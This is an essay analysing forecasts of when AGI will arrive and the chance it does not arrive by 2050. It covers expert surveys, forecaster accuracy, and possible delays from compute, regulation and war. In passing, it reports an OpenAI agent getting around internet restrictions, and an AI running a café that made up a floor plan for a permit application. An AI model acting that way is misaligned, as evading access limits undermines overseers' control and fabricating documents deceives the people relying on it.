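| AI Impacts | 2022 | HLMI | 2059 | Over 50% |
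| AI Impacts | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | Just under 50% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | About 80% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Under 50% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | Over 50% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | "Advanced AI" that passes four tests | 2060 | Over 50% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | "Advanced AI" that passes four tests | 2046 | Under 50% |
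| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 | 79.5% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 | 54.5% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Late 2050s | About 60% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Mid-2050s | About 55% |
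| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI | 2031 | Under 50% |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2043 | 37% |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 40% |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | About 2060 | About 64% |

"Over 50%" and "under 50%" show only which side of 2050 the median falls on, because those sources did not publish enough to calculate a more precise figure. For the 2022 round, Grace and colleagues give a median of 2060, one year later than the median in Portfolio's article.

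In the tournament, "advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. In the same month, a Metaculus question with stricter criteria had a median forecast of 2040. The superforecasters expected their event twenty years later even though it was easier, so the different definitions can't explain the gap.

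The heads of AI companies usually give earlier dates. *Introducing LEAP* collects several of their predictions. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested five to ten years. None of these predictions includes a probability that AGI won't have arrived by 2050, so they can't go in the last column of the table.

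### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of lopsided curves, each determined by two numbers. Two numbers are enough to match two points exactly, but usually not three, so the fitted curve usually only approximates the respondent's answers. For each future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the fitted probabilities across all respondents. The published median date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

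Adamczewski tested these choices on the 2023 data. The fitted curves can be far from an individual's actual answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that passed through all three points, though, the overall results barely changed.

The choice between mean and median makes more difference. Suppose three respondents put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2050 at 1%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 37% and the median is 20%. If their answers for 2100 are 5%, 95% and 100%, the mean is 67% and the median is 95%. A few confident respondents can raise the mean above the median for early dates, while a few sceptics can lower it below the median for later ones.

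This is one reason the published curves have such long tails. The 2023 curve for full automation of labour does not reach 80% until 2843. Few respondents had a curve like that in mind. When Adamczewski looked at individual answers for 2080 and 2100, he found one large group near 0% and another near 100%. He prefers the median respondent to the mean, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

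The wording of the question has a larger effect than the choice of curve. These are the median answers from 2023, before any fitting:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned survey respondents to one of two versions of a question about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Those asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave 2043. The others, asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year, gave 30% for 2043 and did not reach 50% until 2063. Because the assignment was random, the twenty-year difference comes from the wording alone. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

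It's hard to say which version is better. Asking for the year when the probability reaches 50% invites people to assume that such a year exists and is not too far off, while asking about 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that these are the periods worth considering. A forecaster with a settled view would give consistent answers to both, so the mismatch suggests that many researchers were forming an opinion as they answered.

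Superforecasters are inconsistent too. Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. They also gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, though they had earlier given about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The definitions differed, since the later question required AI that could fully replace human labour cheaply or transform the world to the same degree. Even so, about 26% of them thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

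Question wording can greatly change the estimates of people without training in the subject. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two versions of a question, one of which included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers may be harder to sway, but no survey of opinions about 2050 is precise enough to be read to the nearest year.

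### Why full automation comes 56 years after HLMI

In the 2024 round, the median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour. Every round has had a gap like this, and it was even wider in 2022, when the median for full automation was 2164. The gap is strange because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Taken together, the answers imply that little will change for two generations after machines can do everything better than people. Zvi finds this the weirdest part of the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey*.

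On average, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance of arriving within 20 years and full automation a 12% chance. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that no disaster interrupts research, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. If it explained all of it, respondents would have to think that a disaster had about a two-in-three chance of preventing automation that would otherwise have happened.

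The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This made them think about the hardest cases. Someone who reads only "every task" may think of computer work and overlook physical tasks such as plumbing. Other respondents may have estimated when automation would be adopted instead of when it would be feasible.

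Another question in the 2023 survey supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. But this calculation treats each area separately, and the last area to reach human level would take longer than the median one. Defenders of the later date could also argue that thinking about real jobs leads to better answers because it makes people more careful.

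Adamczewski's solution is to combine the two questions. The median respondent then gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The chance that they can't by 2050 is about 78%, compared with just under 50% on the HLMI answers alone. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

Adamczewski also found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date, so a reader who has seen only "2047" or "2042" has seen the earlier of two results from the same survey. The HLMI date still deserves more weight in a forecast of transformative AI. AI could transform the world while surgeons and plumbers still had work, so neither HLMI nor full automation is necessary for the transformation, and the date when the last occupation is automated is an especially poor guide to when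 it begins.

### Who replied

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The 2,052 replies were a response rate of 10%, down from 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues argue that 10% is normal for a survey of this size, because surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about that rate.

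A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspects that they do, because a researcher who isn't worried about AI has less reason to open a survey about its future. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by paying participants and giving them few clues about the subject before they agreed to take part. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would surpass humans, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. It also means that most respondents, though experts on AI, were not experts on when it would surpass humans.

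Senior researchers are underrepresented in the sample. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so the overall date depends partly on where respondents studied.

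The most important group missing from the AI Impacts surveys may be staff at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds its respondents through six academic venues, where these companies now publish less. Their staff have seen unreleased models and may also be more optimistic than other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies.

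LEAP's early results do not show such a split. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on many questions and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading companies, so the industry average could easily hide a difference between those 20 and everyone else. If company staff do expect earlier dates, including more of them would make the AI Impacts medians earlier, but would also add people with a financial stake in rapid progress.

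The 2022 tournament had far fewer experts. Nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and only five forecast when Bostrom would affirm AGI. Over months of debate, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters' agreement therefore comes partly from discussion with one another. They finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

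### What LEAP's median of 2050 means

LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute also published the years by which experts gave a 25% and a 75% conditional chance. Multiplying these by 80% gives the overall chance at other dates:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI | Chance of no AGI |
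|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures imply a surprisingly even hazard rate of about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% a year from then to 2065 and 2% a year for the rest of the century. Half of the probability before 2100 has accumulated by 2050, but the median expert doesn't expect anything special to happen around that year.

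The same correction applies to LEAP's superforecasters, who gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2047 if it arrives by then. That implies a chance of about 45% by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters had put the chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists at about 21%. The questions and many of the forecasters differ, but some of the increase probably reflects four years of progress in AI.

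LEAP asked whether most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the answers also depend on how quickly they would recognise it. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22% said that AGI already existed. That poll used a looser definition, a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). If most of LEAP's panel would take five years to recognise AGI, its figure for 2055 gives the chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance of no AGI by 2050 falls from 60% to about 53%. The panel could also be impressed by a new model and agree too soon, which would make the chance of no AGI by 2050 higher than 60%.

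The panelists may not all have had the same event in mind either. The institute's main definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the announcement refers to the much higher bar of outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

Forecasts about the panel's opinions are also easy to misreport. The institute first presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose a rapid scenario over a slow or moderate one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected to this wording, which the institute had to change.

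The objection is right, because a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 95% sure that she will win the election. Similarly, a panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. The AGI result doesn't have this problem, because LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, though one about the panel's opinion.

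### How well forecasters have done so far

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, so the best available evidence of its accuracy is how well the same kinds of people have done on questions with earlier dates.

Epoch AI scored 421 people who had forecast how AI would change during 2025. They had found the survey mostly through a newsletter and social media, and they expected HLMI far sooner than most researchers do. Half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Some of their median forecasts were close:

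| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
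| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey and o3 had already scored 24%. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold even from the correct starting figure. They also expected far more public concern than there was.

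Most other groups did worse on technical progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. In LEAP's first rounds, only 23% of experts thought AI would master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

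LEAP's forecasts of time horizons were out of date almost immediately. In April and May 2026, experts expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

Researchers' forecasts were especially poor on mathematics. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, their median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians have not fully validated the proof, and doing so could take years, but Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had estimated only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium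 Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

Todd has a stake in this argument. In 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. He does report his own mistakes, most of which were also underestimates. A bigger problem is that the errors he lists are not independent, so they are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones. Forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, and their forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue were too low for that reason.

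At least until 2022, researchers seem to have found many individual tasks harder for AI than they had expected. AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in both 2016 and its later surveys, and by 2023 researchers had moved their dates later for 15 of them. Over the same period, they moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier.

Some predicted dates for general ability have also been too early. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Even Brockman and Huang did not announce AGI until nine months after that. Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 has not yet passed. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That adjustment works for the near-term claims he checked but is little help in judging claims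 like Musk's. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress by Kokotajlo and others. By the AI Futures Project's own count, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Any list of failed arrival dates will consist of early ones, because a forecast of AGI in 2080 can't fail before then unless AGI arrives first. This makes people who predict late dates look more reliable than they have proved to be. Vinge's date is still four years away, and nobody will know for decades whether the researchers who said 2098 were better forecasters.

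### Whether the arrival dates are too late

If experts underestimated progress on benchmarks, their dates for AGI aren't necessarily too late. They would be if the experts had got those dates by working out when AI would pass a series of benchmarks, but many didn't. Someone who thinks AGI needs abilities that no current benchmark measures could forecast every benchmark correctly and still expect AGI in 2060.

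In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group very slightly ahead. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal. Almost all of the 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey included too few real sceptics to show how accurate they are.

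How far a forecaster should revise her estimate when benchmark scores rise depends on how much she thinks benchmarks matter. Suppose she starts with LEAP's 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which she gets by giving equal weight to two views. She puts the chance at 50% if benchmarks measure most of what AGI requires, and at 30% if they mostly measure something else. If scores then rise years ahead of schedule, and she raises the first figure to 80% but leaves the second at 30%, her overall chance becomes 55%.

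But she has also learned that AI can master FrontierMath without being able to do most people's jobs, which is a reason to trust benchmarks less. If she now gives 60% weight to the view that they measure something else, her chance of no AGI by 2050 still falls, from 60% to 50%. If she had ignored this second lesson, it would have fallen to 45%. These numbers are only an illustration, and someone who began with more faith in benchmarks would change their forecast more.

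The AI Impacts median for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since 2016, by 19 years in total, and the Metaculus forecast moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that they have been reacting too slowly. But four surveys are not many, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. That shift could be a single correction, or even an overreaction.

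Revenue is better evidence than benchmarks that the forecast dates are too late, because customers pay for systems they find useful. Epoch's forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. This counts against the idea that AI is getting better at tests without becoming much more useful. It doesn't show that AI can do the remaining parts of most jobs, since AI companies can earn a great deal by selling to programmers alone.

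The case for earlier dates is therefore fairly strong for HLMI and AGI, which are about what AI systems can do. This is especially true of the AI Impacts figures, because respondents gave them in December 2024, before most of the surprising progress. The case is much weaker for a transformed society, because most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that they have been right.

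## Estimating the chance that the technology does not arrive by 2050

AGI could still be missing in 2050 even if recent forecasts have been too cautious. Current methods may lack something essential, growth in chips and investment may slow, governments or companies may hold development back, or a war or other disaster may interrupt it. Most of these would probably delay AGI by a few years. A four-year delay would push its arrival past 2050 if it would otherwise have arrived in 2047, but if it would have arrived in 2030, the delay would have to be more than 20 years.

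A few causes could prevent AGI altogether, such as a permanent ban or the collapse of industrial civilisation. The difference matters a lot for 2050. Suppose the yearly hazard of AGI is constant from 2027, except that it drops to zero during an interruption:

| Interruption | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 (3% hazard) | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 (10% hazard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 8% |
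| Two months | 48% | 8% |
| Three years | 53% | 11% |
| Ten years | 65% | 23% |
| Permanent, from the end of 2030 | 89% | 66% |

Even a permanent halt prevents AGI only if it starts before AGI arrives. With a 10% annual hazard, there is a 34% chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2030.

### What current methods may lack

In 2025 the missing ability that sceptics discussed most was continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. A new employee improves over months, but a language model mostly starts each task with the abilities it had after training, plus whatever notes fit in its context, the text it takes in at once. In a widely read June essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that large companies were getting little from AI because it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, not because managers were too stodgy. Ilya Sutskever, who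 co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argued that AI companies' spending suggests they are not close to a system that learns as people do. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would make little sense if such a system could soon pick up these skills by itself. This is a good argument against an imminent breakthrough, but not a conclusive one. Companies might pay for this training because customers want the skills now, or because a model that codes well speeds up the search for a better learner.

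*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) broadens the objection. It argues that people form compact abstract ideas from a few examples, whereas language models mainly store a vast collection of special cases and need far more data to master each task. If so, scaling up language models alone is unlikely to produce AGI.

The best evidence against the sceptics is how much AI agents improved without a solution to continual learning or the other supposed blockers. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that they were upending his profession. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found no progress on any of the blockers over those months. He thinks agents improved because more computing power and reinforcement learning made mistakes rarer. If a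 task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of the time. At 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look as if the agent has suddenly gained an ability it lacked.

Continual learning still seems to be unsolved. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) finds that researchers still have no unified understanding of the competing methods, and that standard tests don't measure whether a model becomes more competent as conditions change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026), a survey, describes systems that keep what they learn in external memory and stored skills as well as in the model itself. It also discusses structural limits on how much ability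 a system can gain from ever longer context.

Unstructured work is where current systems still fall clearly short. Wiblin reviews several tests of it:

- Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. In a year, the final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000, but the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000.
- Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It dealt with Swedish bureaucracy and managed two baristas, but it made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook eggs. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
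- AA-Briefcase sets a month of work in fields such as product management. The best model completed everything in a task about 3% of the time.

These results are poor, though better than earlier ones, and most new cafés run by people fail too. Wiblin points out that no test shows whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones, so nobody knows whether the gap is closing. He also cites METR's rule of thumb for tasks at a model's 50% time horizon. The model always succeeds at about a third of them, never succeeds at another third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest, so extra attempts help only with that last group.

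Patel doesn't expect a missing ability to delay AGI for very long. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a summary of his June essay, gives his estimate as a 50% chance by 2032 of AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in white-collar work. Toby Ord, a philosopher who favours wide ranges of dates, notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that many firm believers in long timelines now say human-level AI is only 10 or 20 years away. From 2026 that means 2036 to 2046, so many of today's sceptics expect AGI before 2050.

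Current methods would probably fall short until 2050 only if researchers needed several new ideas in a row, or one that is extremely hard to find. Self-driving cars show how long the last part of a problem can take. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list 31 predictions of when self-driving would arrive, starting with a 1940 prediction of 1960. They grade 27 as too optimistic, and the other four had not yet come due. They attribute the delays to the many unusual situations on the road and to the slow, expensive feedback from driving real cars. DeepMind's AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, while Waymo had been working on driving for 14 years. Many jobs resemble driving more than chess in this respect. But far more money and talent now go into general AI than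 ever went into self-driving cars, which should shorten the delay.

### Slower growth after 2030

AI has improved partly because companies keep using much more computing power, and they can't keep increasing it at the current pace for long. Wiblin reports that the world's available computing power triples each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. The difference comes partly from better chips and partly from AI companies taking a growing share of the chips produced. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that in 2022 Nvidia used only about 0.5% of the most advanced chip production, which left room for a hundredfold increase by taking production from phones and laptops.

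Once AI uses most of the world's advanced chips, its computing power can grow only as fast as chip production and quality improve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient over 15 years, or 36% better each year. If the number of chipmaking machines also grows 20% a year, computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year instead of three. High prices might lead manufacturers to build the machines faster, but these are among the most complex devices ever made, with hundreds of thousands of components.

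The money for more computing power may run out before transformative AI arrives. Wiblin puts the industry's investment at about $600 billion in 2026, and says that computing prices have historically fallen by about 30% a year. If prices kept falling at that rate, spending would still have to grow 2.1-fold each year to keep tripling computing power, and would reach nearly $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world economy. But prices are not falling at present. The cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half in the months after AI agents became widely used. Wiblin also estimates that the data centres would need to bring in about $600 billion of revenue a year to give investors a return. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was on track to pass an annual rate of $200 billion by the end of 2026.

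A shortage of electricity is more likely to delay transformative AI by years than by decades. A gas or coal plant takes about four years to build and a nuclear plant about ten, so plants of either kind ordered soon could be running well before 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a two-thirds chance that the world would build 100 large power plants for AGI by 2043, and a one-third chance that it would build 1,000.

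It is harder to judge whether a lack of data will delay transformative AI. Companies can generate practice data cheaply only where feedback is quick, and more computing power does little to speed up feedback that takes months to arrive. AI could therefore learn to program long before it learns to run a company.

Slower growth lowers the yearly chance of AGI because each year tests fewer new levels of computing power. Cotra's anchors make this easy to illustrate. After allowing for better algorithms, a leading training run now amounts to about 10^29 calculations, and her evolution anchor is 10^41. Suppose AGI is equally likely to need each of the 12 tenfold increases in between, and that effective computing power grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030. A third of the range is then behind us. What happens next depends on the pace:

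| Growth after 2030 | Chance of AGI in 2031 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 | Whole range covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 8% | 0% | 2038 |
| Tenfold every three years | 3% | 11% | 2054 |
| Tenfold every five years | 2% | 33% | 2070 |

The last row roughly matches what the chip trend above would give if algorithms stopped improving. The "0%" comes only from the assumption that the range is wide enough, and someone who doubts that more computing power leads to AGI should give every row a much higher chance of failure. Patel expects progress after 2030 to come mostly from algorithms. That makes the date harder to predict, because new ideas come at irregular times and researchers also need computing power to test them.

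### Pauses, bans and regulation

AI companies slowed their own work several times in 2026, but only briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned run that lasted until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after one of its agents got around internet restrictions in September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

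Delays of weeks or a few months barely change the chance that the technology arrives by 2050, as the table at the start of this section shows. A shelved release may not delay research at all, because the company can still use the model internally. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates in November, after all of these events. The pauses matter more as evidence that companies will stop work when something goes wrong, even at some disadvantage to themselves. A much worse incident might lead to a much longer halt.

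Most calls to slow AI development also ask for much less than a delay of decades. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) asks for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, listed by Wiblin, that calls for an international effort to develop tools to manage the speed of development. Without such tools, no government could enforce a long pause. President Trump has promised not to hold AI back, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), though his policy may not outlast his term. Ord is more hopeful about restraint, and says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are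 both possible.

Societies have held back some technologies for decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the examples of biological weapons, nuclear power since the 1970s, and human cloning since the 1990s. They also mention consumer genetic testing, though the United States restricted it only from 2013 to 2017. AI is harder to hold back than cloning or biological weapons because so many businesses already pay for it. Nuclear power is a better comparison because it was also valuable, but countries that restricted it had other ways to generate electricity, and some countries kept building reactors.

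A ban would be easiest to enforce at the start, because training needs huge data centres and chips that come from very few factories. But if algorithms kept improving even 1.5-fold a year under a ban, after ten years the same project would need about a sixtieth of the computing power, so governments would have to keep tightening the limits. If a ban ended in 2040, progress might then be very fast, as developers used the chips and ideas that had built up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that human regulation delays AGI past 2043 at 30%, and add a 10% chance that early AGI systems slow development themselves or advise people to. For a delay past 2050, 30% seems too high for anyone who expects AGI in the early 2030s, because governments would have very little time to agree on a ban and would then have to keep it for almost twenty years.

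### War, pandemic and depression

A war over Taiwan is the most likely shock to cut off the supply of chips. In 2019 Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The chairman of TSMC, the company that makes them, has said that its factories could not run after an invasion because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite six superforecasters whose median estimate in 2021 was a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If that risk stayed constant, it would be 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settle on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past their deadline, so they put the overall chance of such a delay from war at 30%.

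They are less worried about the other shocks, allowing a 10% chance of delay from pandemics, natural or engineered, and 5% from a depression. The 5% may be too low now that AI depends on such large investments, since disappointing revenue could cause a crash in AI spending without a wider slump. The longest delay they mention followed the depression of the 1930s, when American patent applications fell by over 40%. Applications did not regain their earlier level until the 1960s, though inventors produced a great deal in the meantime.

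Most shocks would delay AGI by less than a decade. If Taiwan's chip production stopped, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's factories elsewhere could take over within years, and companies could keep using the chips they already had. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave shocks so much weight because they expected that AGI, if it arrived by 2043, would arrive in the last five years, when any delay would push it past 2043. They advise people who expect AGI within five or ten years to use much lower estimates of these risks. A war could also speed up AI if governments started to fund it as a weapon. Only a catastrophe that destroyed the industrial economy, or left people unwilling to rebuild it, would be likely to prevent AGI permanently.

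### Ten steps and a chance below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine all these obstacles into one estimate. They divide the path to "transformative AGI" into ten steps and give each a probability, on the assumption that the steps before it have succeeded. Multiplying them gives the chance that all ten succeed:

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Running product | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
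| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% | 90% |
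| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |

The event requires much more than most definitions of AGI do. AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for at most about $25 an hour, and it must already be in use on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it cost too much to run. So an estimate of 0.4% by 2043 is compatible with a high chance of AGI as most forecasters define it.

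The lowest probability is for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, at least 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They are very unsure how much of this computation AGI would need. But companies already make a profit from AI that does skilled programming, so 16% now looks too low, at least for office work. The result changes quickly as this and other steps are raised:

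| Changes, each added to those above | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.4% |
| Cost from 16% to 80% | 2% |
| Fast learning from 40% to 90% | 4.5% |
| Chips and power from 46% to 90% | 9% |
| Algorithms from 60% to 95% | 14% |
| Robots no longer required | 23% |
| All five derailment steps together from 38% to 80% | 49% |

As the essay warns, greatly raising the probabilities of three steps still leaves the overall chance below 10%. But the last row describes someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive early enough that a few bad years wouldn't delay it past the deadline, and who doesn't require robots, which is not an extreme view.

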